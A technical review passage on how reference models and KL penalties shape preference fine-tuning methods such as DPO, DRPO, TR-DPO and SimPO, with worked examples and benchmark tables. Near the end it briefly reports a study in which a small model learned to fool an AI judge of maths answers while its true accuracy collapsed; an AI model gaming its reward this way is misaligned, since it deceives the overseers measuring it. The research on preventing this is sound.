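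The source of the data is often unknown. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, point out that the responses in UltraFeedback come from a pool of models. Some of these are proprietary, such as GPT-4, so someone fine-tuning a smaller model can't look up the probabilities they assign to the responses. No single model in the pool describes the data, so even someone with access to all of them would need to average their probabilities, weighted by each model's share of the responses, to get the right denominator.

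The substitute that Rafailov and colleagues use when the source is unavailable, a model fine-tuned on the preferred responses, differs from the source in a predictable way. If both responses in a pair come independently from μ, the preferred one is y with probability

2μ(y)q(y),

where q(y) is the chance that y beats another response from μ. A perfect imitator of the preferred responses therefore gives at most twice the source's probability to any response, but far too little to responses that nearly always lose. In DPO this shifts the ideal log-odds of A over B by log[q(A)/q(B)], which is usually a modest lean in the direction the labels already favour. For importance sampling the same substitute is useless, as the next example shows.

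### Two estimators and their combination

Xu and colleagues judge a policy π by its total preference, the probability that people prefer a response from π to one from the source μ. Let g(y,y′) be the probability that people prefer y to y′. Each data record contains two responses from μ, Y₁ and Y₂, and a label Z, which is 1 if the person preferred Y₁ and 0 otherwise.

The direct estimator samples responses y from π and averages ĝ(y,Y₁) and ĝ(y,Y₂), where ĝ is a preference model. It doesn't use the reference, because the recorded responses are already samples from μ, but any error in ĝ carries over to the estimate.

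The importance-sampling estimator uses the labels and the reference, without a preference model:

½ E[ŵ(Y₁)Z + ŵ(Y₂)(1 − Z)], where ŵ(y) = π(y)/π̂_ref(y).

The combined estimator starts from the direct estimate and adds a correction:

½ E[(ŵ(Y₁) − ŵ(Y₂))(Z − ĝ(Y₁,Y₂))].

The difference Z − ĝ is the preference model's error on an actual label. If ĝ is right, these errors average zero for every pair, so the correction also averages to zero, even if the weights are wrong. If the weights are right, the correction cancels the direct estimate's error on average. Statisticians call such an estimator doubly robust because it needs only ĝ or the weights to be correct.

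Suppose the source gives responses A and B probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, people prefer B to A 75 percent of the time, and the new policy always answers B. Its true total preference is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.70. Suppose also that the preference model wrongly treats the two responses as equally good, and that the reference wrongly gives B a probability of 0.4.

| Ingredients | Direct | Importance sampling | Combined |
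|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Wrong preference model | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Wrong reference | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Both wrong | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

When the direct estimate and the reference are both wrong, the combined estimate's error equals the direct estimate's error multiplied by 1 − μ(B)/π̂_ref(B). That factor is one-half here, but if the reference gives B a probability of 0.05, the factor is −3 and the combined estimate is 1.30, which is impossible for a probability and much worse than the direct estimate. For this method, giving a response too little probability is therefore more dangerous than giving it too much.

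A model trained only on preferred responses would give B a probability of 0.28, and the importance-sampling estimate would be 0.2 × 0.70/0.28, or 0.50. Every policy would score exactly one-half, because the factor q(y) in the reference cancels the win rate that the estimator is meant to measure. When the source is unknown, Xu and colleagues instead propose fitting the reference to both responses in each pair.

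### From an estimate to a trained policy

Their training method, doubly robust preference optimization (DRPO), maximizes the combined estimate minus β KL(π||π̂_ref) over policies π. Two theorems bound how far the resulting policy falls short of the best one in the class. In both, the reference error is the root mean square of π̂_ref(y)/μ(y) − 1 over responses from the source. When this error is small, it is approximately the root mean square of the log-error relative to μ.

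Theorem 5 measures the shortfall in total preference and does not require the Bradley-Terry model. With n comparisons and a policy class of complexity v, the shortfall is at most of the order of

β + √(v/n) + v/n + (reference error × preference-model error).

Theorem 7 assumes that Bradley-Terry holds and measures the shortfall in expected true reward, which allows a comparison with PPO and DPO. In the table, c is a positive constant.

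| Method | Term from the penalty | Term from limited data | Term from wrong models |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | β | √(v/n) + v/n | Reward error |
| DPO | exp(−c/β) | √(v/n)/β | Reference error |
| DRPO | β | √(v/n) + v/n | Reward error × reference error |

If the reward and reference errors are both 0.1, their product is 0.01. The product also shrinks faster than either error as the amount of data n grows. If each error falls as n^(−0.3), their product falls as n^(−0.6), which is faster than the sampling term does.

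The table leaves out constants that depend on the most demanding assumption, which is that π/μ and π/π̂_ref both stay below some limit, 1/ε, for every response and every policy in the class. A policy ten nats from the reference must have a ratio of at least 22,000 for some response, and rare responses can have far larger ones. In the appendix, the model-error term is multiplied by 1/ε for DRPO but only by 1/√ε for PPO. Ignoring the other constants, DRPO's term is smaller only if the reference error is below √ε. With ratios up to 22,000, that means an error below 0.7 percent on whole responses, which is hard for a language model to achieve. These are upper bounds, so DRPO may still do better in practice, but the product alone doesn't guarantee it.

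The DPO bound needs even stronger assumptions. Both the source and the reference must give every possible response a probability of at least ε, and the best response must have a reward higher than the second best by a fixed amount. Neither assumption is realistic for text, because the number of possible responses is huge and a good answer can be reworded without getting worse.

Xu and colleagues clip the weights to between 0.04 and 2.5 during training, which reduces noise but gives up some of the protection. In the example, clipping reduces B's weight from its correct value of 5 to 2.5. With the wrong preference model and a perfect reference, this lowers the combined estimate from 0.70 to 0.60, leaving half of the original error.

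### What PPO's robustness means

Xu and colleagues classify PPO as robust to a wrong reference because the reference error doesn't appear in its bound. But the bound concerns only expected reward, so a policy with high reward would satisfy it however far the policy was from the intended reference. The bound also becomes small only when β is small, and the penalty hardly matters then.

The reference matters even for reward, although the notation doesn't show it. The term written as β stands for β times the KL divergence of the best policy from the reference. Suppose the best policy always gives the good response from the earlier case, whose reference probability should be 10⁻³ but is 10⁻⁹. At β = 0.05, the error raises this term from 0.35 to 1.04, which makes the bound useless for rewards between 0 and 1.

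The contrast with DPO is also weaker than the table suggests. PPO and DPO have the same exact optimum, so the same wrong reference reduces their reward equally at that optimum. In the earlier example, where the reference gave A and B probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 instead of 0.6 and 0.4, the error reduced the reward by 0.18 at β = 0.5, 0.04 at β = 0.25 and about 0.0001 at β = 0.1. Xu and colleagues argue that DPO's shortfall cannot converge to zero if the reference error stays constant, but for the exact optimum of a flexible policy, this is true only if β also stays constant.

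DRPO still has π̂_ref in its penalty, and it is guaranteed to reach the best policy only if β approaches zero. Its double robustness therefore protects against a wrong model of the data source, but if a designer keeps a substantial penalty so that the policy stays near some trusted behaviour, a wrong reference causes the same error as in PPO. Using separate models for the weights and the penalty would at least let the designer choose each for its own purpose.

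### Unknown sources, noisy labels and poor references

Several DPO variants are called robust, but they guard against different problems. Two, χ²PO and DPO with an added supervised loss, guard against over-optimization, where the policy exploits mistakes about responses that the data barely cover. Their guarantees require the reference to be the source, or at least a known policy that the source covers well. Barla and colleagues note that neither guarantee applies to UltraFeedback.

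Their own method, PEPO, needs no model of the source. It trains several DPO policies on separate parts of the data and takes the minimum of their rescaled probabilities, which favours responses on which the policies agree. The data must still cover the responses of a good policy, but the source's probabilities for those responses can be unknown. On AlpacaEval 2.0, PEPO beat the starting Llama model in 76.1 percent of comparisons, against 70.7 percent for χ²PO and 69.7 percent for DPO with the supervised loss. With Mistral, the figures were 87.2, 82.8 and 72.4 percent.

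Barla and colleagues attribute the advantage to the unknown source, and report that the advantage narrows in a synthetic test where the responses do come from the reference. The theory only loosely supports the language-model results. It treats every prompt and response as a separate table entry, and even for a single prompt with three responses it would require 19 policies for 95 percent confidence, whereas the best results came from two or three. PEPO also keeps the original reference in its objective, so if the reference is wrong about the behaviour to stay close to, that error still affects the trained model.

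Other methods deal with noisy labels. Conservative DPO (cDPO) allows for some probability that a label is flipped, and rDPO corrects the loss for an assumed flip rate. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, instead use distributionally robust optimization, which trains against the worst case within a set of plausible distributions. If the estimated share of people who prefer a response is q, the worst case can differ from it by up to √(ρq(1 − q)), where a larger ρ allows a larger shift. With ρ = 0.04, a share of 70 percent becomes 61 percent when the policy already favours that response, which discourages overconfidence. The method doesn't vary the responses themselves, which Kim and colleagues consider reliable because the reference usually generates them. However, they test the method on UltraFeedback, whose responses the reference did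 not generate.

*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) deals with poor references as well as label noise, although its method, Dr. DPO, is sometimes grouped with the label-noise methods. In one experiment, the researchers added movie reviews from an untuned GPT-2-large to the supervised fine-tuning data and left the preference data unchanged. DPO earned much less reward with the resulting reference. When all the fine-tuning data were poor, β = 0.01 worked better than β = 0.1. In a second experiment, on Anthropic's dialogue data, they added rejected responses to the fine-tuning set, and the best β fell as the share of rejected responses rose.

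So the remedy for a poor reference is ordinary DPO with a smaller β. A simple explanation is that a smaller β lets good labels override a bad reference. Wu and colleagues instead interpret this as distributional robustness, with the KL limit defining the set of plausible distributions. That analogy is strained, because robust methods optimize for the worst distribution in the set, whereas KL-constrained tuning picks the one with the highest reward.

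Dr. DPO introduces a new loss to handle flipped labels, which a smaller β did not fix. The loss weights each pair in proportion to p^(1/β′), where p is the probability that the current policy's implicit reward assigns to the label. At the default β′ = 1, a label with a probability of 90 percent counts nine times as much as one with a probability of 10 percent. With 40 percent of the labels flipped, Dr. DPO's responses beat the dataset's preferred ones in 61.7 percent of comparisons, compared with 49.0 percent for DPO's.

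### Testing the combined method

In the cleanest test of double robustness, Xu and colleagues controlled every part of the setup. They fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter model on IMDb movie reviews, had it complete five-word openings, and labelled pairs of completions with a sentiment classifier. They then trained a DPO policy on these labels. Sampling directly from this policy showed that its true total preference over the fine-tuned model was 0.681.

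The wrong reference was the same model before fine-tuning, and the wrong preference model produced random numbers between 0 and 1. Over 500 simulations, the combined estimator came close to the true value if either the reference or the preference model was right. With both wrong, its error was much larger and hardly fell beyond 800 comparisons.

They repeated the test with a 7-billion-parameter model. The table shows the typical error in the estimated probability, calculated as the square root of the mean squared error they reported.

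| Ingredients | 500 comparisons | 2,000 comparisons | 3,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.047 | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| Wrong preference model | 0.158 | 0.129 | 0.129 |
| Wrong reference | 0.259 | 0.116 | 0.092 |
| Both wrong | 0.515 | 0.208 | 0.214 |

Getting either the preference model or the reference right clearly helps, but in the row with the wrong preference model, the error stays the same between 2,000 and 3,000 comparisons, when the theory predicts it should fall by about 18 percent. The researchers clipped the weights at 100 in these runs, which may have left a bias that more data can't remove. With the wrong reference, where the method relies mostly on the preference model, the error keeps falling as expected.

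The training experiments used summaries of Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and a one-billion-parameter model. In comparisons by an automated judge, DRPO's summaries won 57.5 percent of the time against ORPO, 63.5 percent against cDPO, 65.0 percent against rDPO, 69.5 percent against RSO, 72.5 percent against Dr. DPO, 90.0 percent against CPO and 98.5 percent against IPO. DRPO also beat standard PPO and DPO by a wide margin.

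Xu and colleagues present this as evidence of robustness to a wrong reference. They argue that the reference is wrong because its developers trained it on a filtered subset of the data, but they did not deliberately introduce an error and compare the results with those from a correct reference. Their premise is plausible, since the reference learned from summaries written by people, while the comparisons include summaries from several models. Without a correct reference to compare against, we can't tell how much of DRPO's advantage comes from handling the mismatch.

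DRPO differs from the DPO variants in other ways that could explain the result. It uses a separate preference model and samples fresh responses from the policy during training, while DPO learns only from the recorded pairs. The variants mostly ran with default settings, and a loss rate of 98.5 percent suggests that the IPO run had gone wrong. The comparison also didn't try the smaller β that Dr. DPO's developers recommend for a poor reference. ORPO, which has no reference model, came closest to DRPO, as one would expect if the reference were the problem. But CPO has no reference model either, and it lost nine times out of ten.

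In the dialogue experiment, which used Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, the reference should describe the source better because Xu and colleagues had fine-tuned it on both the preferred and the rejected responses. DRPO with a Bradley-Terry preference model beat PPO in 57 percent of comparisons but only matched DPO. A version with a more general preference model, which allows cyclic preferences, did best. On instructions from outside the dataset, DRPO performed about as well as cDPO, rDPO and Dr. DPO and better than the other variants. The smaller advantage over DPO fits the theory, which predicts that the correction helps less when the reference is close to the source. But the two experiments also used different base models, tasks and judging instructions, so the reference may not explain the smaller advantage.

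## Experiments that swap, update or remove the reference

Developers usually start fine-tuning from the same supervised model they use as the reference. If they replace that model with a worse one, both the starting weights and the penalty change, and either could explain a poor result. The most informative experiments therefore change the reference but keep the starting weights and data the same.

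### Varying the pull of an unchanged reference

The ranking accuracies in the section on DPO come from a β sweep in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, by Liu, Liu and Cohan. They used the starting model as the reference and changed only β, keeping the starting model, preference data and training recipe fixed. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 scores, which are percentage win rates against GPT-4's answers, adjusted for the GPT-4 judge's bias towards long responses.

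| β | mistral-7b | tulu-2-7b |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | Degenerate text |

Both models scored best with β well below 0.1, the value earlier developers had used for the same starting models. The smaller differences in score mean little, because *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) reports standard deviations of 0.5 to 0.9 points on this benchmark, and those don't include variation between training runs. The collapse of tulu-2-7b is much clearer, since it had its best score at β = 0.02 and produced unusable output at β = 0.005. A smaller model (1.5 billion parameters) also peaked at 0.02 and degenerated at 0.001.

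Liu, Liu and Cohan looked for the cause in individual tokens. As β fell, a small set of tokens ended up with probabilities very different from the reference's. Among common tokens, the end-of-response token's probability fell the most, which helps explain why mistral-7b's average answer grew from 205 tokens to 359 at β = 0.01. A penalty on whole responses does little to prevent extreme changes in a few tokens' probabilities, and the researchers suggest that these changes make training unstable.

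### Borrowing a stronger model's probabilities

Liu, Liu and Cohan then kept the starting models and swapped the reference. One replacement was mistral-v0.2, a better-tuned relative of mistral-7b that scores 20.55 on AlpacaEval 2. The other was the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which scores 34.40.

| Starting model | Reference | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
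| mistral-7b | mistral-v0.2 | 18.74 | 20.25 | 19.58 | 17.18 | 15.34 |
| mistral-7b | Llama 3 | 13.29 | 9.59 | 10.99 | 15.37 | 11.70 |
| tulu-2-7b | mistral-v0.2 | 7.61 | 7.85 | Degenerate | Degenerate | Degenerate |
| tulu-2-7b | Llama 3 | 9.79 | 11.17 | 10.31 | 9.16 | 3.29 |

Mistral-7b scored up to 4 points higher with mistral-v0.2 as its reference than with itself. Tulu-2-7b, trained with the same reference, scored lower than it had before DPO. It comes from Llama 2 and did best with Llama 3 as its reference, so Liu, Liu and Cohan conclude that a stronger reference helps only when it is similar to the model being trained.

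The evidence for that rule is weak. It comes from only four pairings, and tulu-2-7b gained just 0.7 points with Llama 3 over its best score with itself as the reference, which is within the noise. Llama 3 also uses a different tokenizer from tulu-2-7b, so the two models are not especially closely related. DPO can still combine them because it needs only the total log-probability of each response. The failure of tulu-2-7b with mistral-v0.2 is harder to attribute to noise, because three of the five runs degenerated.

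Much of mistral-7b's gain probably came from copying the better model, mistral-v0.2. At β = 10, the DPO loss on a pair almost vanishes once the policy margin exceeds the reference margin by half a nat, and it rises by about 10 for every nat the policy margin falls short. Training therefore pushes the policy to favour the preferred response at least as strongly as the reference does, and then nearly stops. That alone took mistral-7b from 7.57 to 18.74. No setting produced a model that beat mistral-v0.2.

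### Damaging the reference on purpose

A direct test of the theory would leave the starting weights alone and add noise, quantization error or poisoned training data only to the copy of the model used in the penalty. A brief literature search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that did this, which is weak evidence that none exists. A team that already runs DPO could do this experiment with little extra work. It would have both the original and the altered copy, so it could compute δ on every response and check whether the tuned log-odds shift by δ(A) − δ(B) at each β, as the exact formula predicts.

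The closest experiment is another by Liu, Liu and Cohan, who had a different purpose. They trained mistral-7b using the SFT model's probability of the response without the prompt as the reference. They kept the starting weights and data the same, and reported a best β of 0.01 for both references. The score fell from 16.25 to 13.63, so the damaged reference removed about 30 percent of DPO's improvement over the starting model.

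That is a modest loss for a reference that isn't conditioned on the prompt. DPO uses only the difference between the reference's log-probabilities for two responses to the same prompt. If conditioning on the prompt would raise both log-probabilities by about 50 nats, omitting it causes a large error in each but hardly changes the difference. An explicit KL penalty on the policy's own samples would benefit less from this cancellation, because it also compares relevant answers with irrelevant ones.

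The previous section's experiments with deliberately bad references don't fill the gap either. Xu and colleagues swapped in an untuned reference to test an estimator of a finished policy's quality, and Wu and colleagues spoiled the fine-tuning data, which changed the starting weights as well as the reference.

### Letting the reference follow the policy

Gorbatovski and colleagues keep the starting model but let the reference change during DPO. Their method, TR-DPO, has two versions. The soft version updates the reference's weights after every training step:

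new reference weights = α × policy weights + (1 − α) × old reference weights.

The hard update rule copies the policy into the reference every τ steps. The paper also applies both rules to IPO and a third preference method, KTO.

They want to counter DPO's tendency, described earlier, to move probability from both responses in a pair to text outside the data. They suspect that training can't easily reverse this once the weight on each pair has shrunk. A hard update makes the policy and reference margins equal again, which returns every weight to ½. In a toy problem, ordinary DPO moved probability to responses outside the data, while both versions of TR-DPO made such responses less likely.

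On UltraFeedback, the gains with Llama-3-8B were large. Starting from a model fine-tuned on chat data, DPO scored 18.2 on AlpacaEval 2, the soft version 27.3 and the hard version 27.7. Starting from Meta's own instruction-tuned model, the scores were 40.3, 43.5 and 42.8, in the same order. But Gorbatovski and colleagues took the DPO scores from an earlier paper whose setup they copied, so small differences in setup could account for part of the gain.

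The TR-DPO study ran its own baselines on dialogue and summarization, with Pythia models of three sizes and β fixed at 0.05. GPT-4 compared the outputs on 500 prompts per task. TR-DPO won more often than it lost in eight of the twelve comparisons. The soft version lost both comparisons at 6.9 billion parameters, and both versions narrowly lost on summarization at 12 billion.

With the settings that worked best, the reference is almost the same model as the policy, so the loss barely pulls the policy toward the SFT model. If training steps are steady, a soft reference trails the policy by (1 − α)/α steps, which is a quarter of a step at α = 0.8, the value in the Llama runs. Every pair therefore keeps a weight near ½, and how far the policy moves from the SFT model depends on the learning rate and the number of steps.

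Gorbatovski and colleagues also measured how far the Pythia 2.8B policies had moved from the original SFT model at different values of β, and used GPT-4 to score the policies' responses to 150 provocative prompts. At small divergences, the methods scored similarly. At larger ones, ordinary DPO got worse while the versions that update the reference kept improving for longer. Two models at the same KL divergence from the SFT model can therefore differ a lot in quality.

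### What repeated resets do to the anchor

Long reinforcement learning runs have a similar problem with a fixed reference. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that training on automatically checked answers stalls after a few hundred steps because the KL penalty grows until it dominates the objective. The remedy is to replace the reference periodically with a recent copy of the policy. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) resets the reference this way throughout a long run and finds that the KL penalty is still useful between resets because it keeps outputs varied and training stable.

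In the exact theory, a stall is what one should expect near the optimum for a given β, where any further gain in reward costs as much in penalty. A reset moves the optimum, because the exponents add from round to round, as noted earlier. If the reward and β stay the same and each round reaches its exact solution, then after k rounds

π_k(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(k r(y)/β).

This is the solution for a single run with a penalty weight of β/k.

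The three-response case from the first section shows what a developer would see on a monitor. The original reference gives the responses probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. Their rewards are −2, −1 and 0, and β is 1 in every round.

| Round | Probability of the best response | KL from the latest reference | KL from the original reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.15 nats | 0.15 nats |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.18 nats | 0.69 nats |
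| 3 | 0.38 | 0.18 nats | 1.59 nats |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.15 nats | 2.68 nats |

The divergence from the latest reference never exceeds 0.18 nats, and its sum over the four rounds is 0.66. The divergence from the original reference is four times that sum. A KL budget that restarts with each new reference is therefore a poor measure of the total distance, and a developer who cares how far the model has moved from the original has to keep a copy of the original and measure against it.

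Resets compound the reward's error but not the original reference's. The original reference still appears only once in the formula, so its error in the log-odds stays at δ(a) − δ(b). The reward's error is added in every round, so after k rounds it is k[e(a) − e(b)]/β. Resets therefore suit a team that trusts its reward more than its reference. In the earlier example, the two errors together made the odds 4.1 times too high. Five rounds would make them about 220 times too high, with nearly all of the increase coming from the reward.

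Gorbatovski and colleagues found that a lower β didn't work as well as resets in their DPO experiments, although it would if only the exact solution mattered. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, offer one explanation of why resets help in reinforcement learning. On a summarization task, resets led to flatter regions, where small changes to the weights barely change the reward, and the reward model was more accurate there. Their theory assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, so for language models the support is mainly experimental. In long runs, the benefit may also come partly from resetting the optimizer, since *Scaling Up RL* clears the optimizer's accumulated state at every reference reset.

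### A first run as a guide for the second

In *Pre-DPO*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) change the reference but not the starting point. They first train a model with DPO or SimPO. Then they return to the original SFT weights and run DPO on the same data, using the trained model as a guiding reference.

The guide changes how much weight each pair gets from the first step. In ordinary DPO, every pair starts with a weight of ½. Suppose the first run raised the margin on one pair by 20 nats and lowered it on another by 20. At β = 0.05, the second run starts with a weight of 0.73 on the first pair and 0.27 on the second, so it concentrates on the pairs whose margins the first run raised.

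Pan and colleagues tuned each method's settings separately and tested Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models. The guide raised AlpacaEval 2 scores in all eight comparisons, by 2.5 points on average. To rule out extra training as the explanation, they also ran ordinary DPO for two passes through the data, which takes as much compute as Pre-DPO. On the two Llama models, two-pass DPO scored 11.0 and 35.2, compared with 12.5 and 39.3 with the guide.

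The exact theory predicts almost none of this gain. A guiding reference model trained at β₁ already contains the factor exp(r/β₁), so a second run at β₂ has the same optimum as a single run whose 1/β equals 1/β₁ + 1/β₂. For the Llama base model, the best values were 0.005 and 0.05, which combine to a β of 0.0045, hardly different from the first run's 0.005. The gain must come from the path training takes, the weighting of pairs or chance.

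Chance could plausibly explain some of the results. When Pan and colleagues split the data in half, a guide trained on the same half added 2.3 points on one half but only 0.2 on the other. Liu, Liu and Cohan had tried nearly the same procedure with mistral-7b a year earlier. One of their five new runs scored 16.75, above the guide's 16.24, and the other four scored below the guide. Both studies found that a guiding reference works best with a larger β. The gains don't settle which pairs should get more weight, since HyPO also beat DPO by giving more weight to pairs that the reference misranks.

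### Several references at once

An objective can also penalize distance from several models at the same time. Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models*, prove that the exact solution for references π₁, …, π_K with weights α₁, …, α_K that sum to one is

π(y) ∝ π₁(y)^α₁ × … × π_K(y)^α_K × exp(r(y)/β).

The combined reference is the weighted geometric mean described earlier, which averages the models' log-errors. Swapping the arguments of every KL term makes it the ordinary weighted average instead, so the models' errors combine very differently.

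The example below uses two models with equal weights, one correct and one faulty, and a response whose reward is 5β above that of the alternatives. In the first row, the response is bad, and the faulty model gives it a probability of 10⁻² instead of 10⁻⁶. In the second row, the response is good, and the faulty model gives it a probability of 10⁻⁸ instead of 10⁻². The entries are the response's probabilities after tuning with the usual penalty and each choice of reference.

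| Response | Correct model | Faulty model | Geometric mean | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, overstated | 0.015% | 60% | 1.5% | 43% |
| Good, understated | 60% | 0.00015% | 0.15% | 43% |

The geometric mean halves the log-error in both rows, which removes most of the damage from the overstatement but leaves the good response rare. The ordinary average keeps most of the overstatement and nearly corrects the understatement. If the faulty model assigns the good response zero probability, the geometric mean does too, no matter how many other models give it a positive probability. The geometric mean is better than the ordinary average for keeping bad behaviour rare, though it is less strict than taking the minimum over the models.

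Aminian and colleagues also show that, with n preference comparisons, the method's shortfall is at most of order 1/n in the regularized objective and 1/√n in expected reward. They assume bounded rewards, a finite set of candidate reward functions and a limit on π/π̂_ref for every policy within the KL budget.

The constants are large. Even with the best possible coverage, the first bound falls below 1 only after about 690,000 comparisons, assuming rewards between 0 and 1, β = 0.1, a thousand candidate reward functions and 95 percent confidence. That is more than ten times the size of UltraFeedback. The theorem concerns errors in the learned reward and takes the references as given, so it doesn't show that adding models makes the combined reference more accurate.

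### Training without a reference

SimPO and ORPO drop the reference model from preference training and restrain the policy in other ways. SimPO's loss for a pair is

−log σ(β[ℓ(y_w) − ℓ(y_l)] − γ),

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token and γ is a margin that the preferred response should win by. ORPO adds a supervised loss on the preferred responses.

How reference-free methods compare with DPO depends heavily on tuning. With mistral-7b, ORPO scored 14.7 on AlpacaEval 2, which beats an earlier DPO model trained at β = 0.1 (13.4) but not one trained at β = 0.01 (16.25). Pan and colleagues tuned both DPO and SimPO from the same starting weights. SimPO won clearly on the two base models, by 34.7 to 24.8 on Qwen, while DPO won narrowly on the two instruction-tuned models. For both base models, the best β for DPO was 0.005, the lowest value they tried, so constraining the model even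 less to the reference might have narrowed the gap.

Liu, Liu and Cohan ran a purer test by deleting the reference from the DPO loss without replacing it. Their best model without the reference scored 12.84, compared with 16.25 for DPO. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) cites their work as evidence that the reference is a necessary restraint. SimPO's results suggest the weaker conclusion that preference training needs some restraint and the reference is one way to provide it.

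This test also shows how far a trained model can be from the exact optimum. Without a reference, the optimum is proportional to exp(r(y)/β), as if the reference gave every string the same probability. The best β was 100, and for rewards of ordinary size, exp(r/100) is nearly the same for every string, so the exact optimum is close to random text. The trained model wrote long, readable answers because it started from the SFT weights and training never took it near the optimum.

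In reinforcement learning, the use of a KL penalty now depends on the source of the reward. According to Lambert, most RLHF systems still use one. Many developers have dropped it where a program checks the answers. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two large-scale examples, including DAPO, and describes the penalty as a last-resort hedge that limits the damage from a bad reward but does not fix the reward itself. Ackermann and colleagues give the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models as further examples, and warn that omitting the penalty encourages reward hacking when the reward comes from a learned model or an AI judge.

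Ackermann and colleagues also replace the KL penalty with one that needs no reference. It penalizes the squared size of the reward gradient, steering training toward flat regions. In one run, a small Qwen model learned to fool an AI judge of maths answers, and its true accuracy collapsed as the gradient grew. The gradient penalty prevented this. It also did better than a KL penalty across their experiments, and it can't inherit a reference's errors. But it guards only against sharp peaks in the reward, and they acknowledge that a policy could still settle in a flat but wrong region.

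### What the starting weights preserve

With β = 0, the objective no longer mentions the original model, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Training still begins from that model, though, and an idealized update shows how much of it can remain. Suppose each step multiplies the probability of every response by exp(ηr(y)), where η is the step size, and rescales the total to one. After t steps the policy is

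π_t(y) ∝ π_start(y) exp(ηt r(y)).

This is the exact KL-regularized solution with the starting model as the reference and β = 1/(ηt). Errors in the starting model carry over to the fine-tuned model just as errors in a reference do, and stopping earlier has the same effect as a larger β.

Ordinary gradient training can be worse than this. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 20 percent of the time and by method B 2 percent of the time, gets it wrong otherwise, and earns the same reward for either method. With a KL penalty toward the starting model, the exact optimum keeps the ratio of A to B at 10 to 1. Without the penalty, if the model has one adjustable score per outcome and follows the reward gradient, A's score rises faster because the model produces A more often. By the time 95 percent of answers are correct, the ratio is about 75 to 1. A real network shares weights between responses,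 so these numbers won't apply to it, but removing the penalty doesn't remove the starting model's bias.

Behaviour that the reward doesn't measure is less secure. A program that checks a final answer doesn't assess the model's tone, its honesty in conversation or its refusals of dangerous requests. Without a KL penalty, these survive only if the updates that improve the maths happen not to disturb them. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* warns that training at β = 0 can cause catastrophic forgetting.
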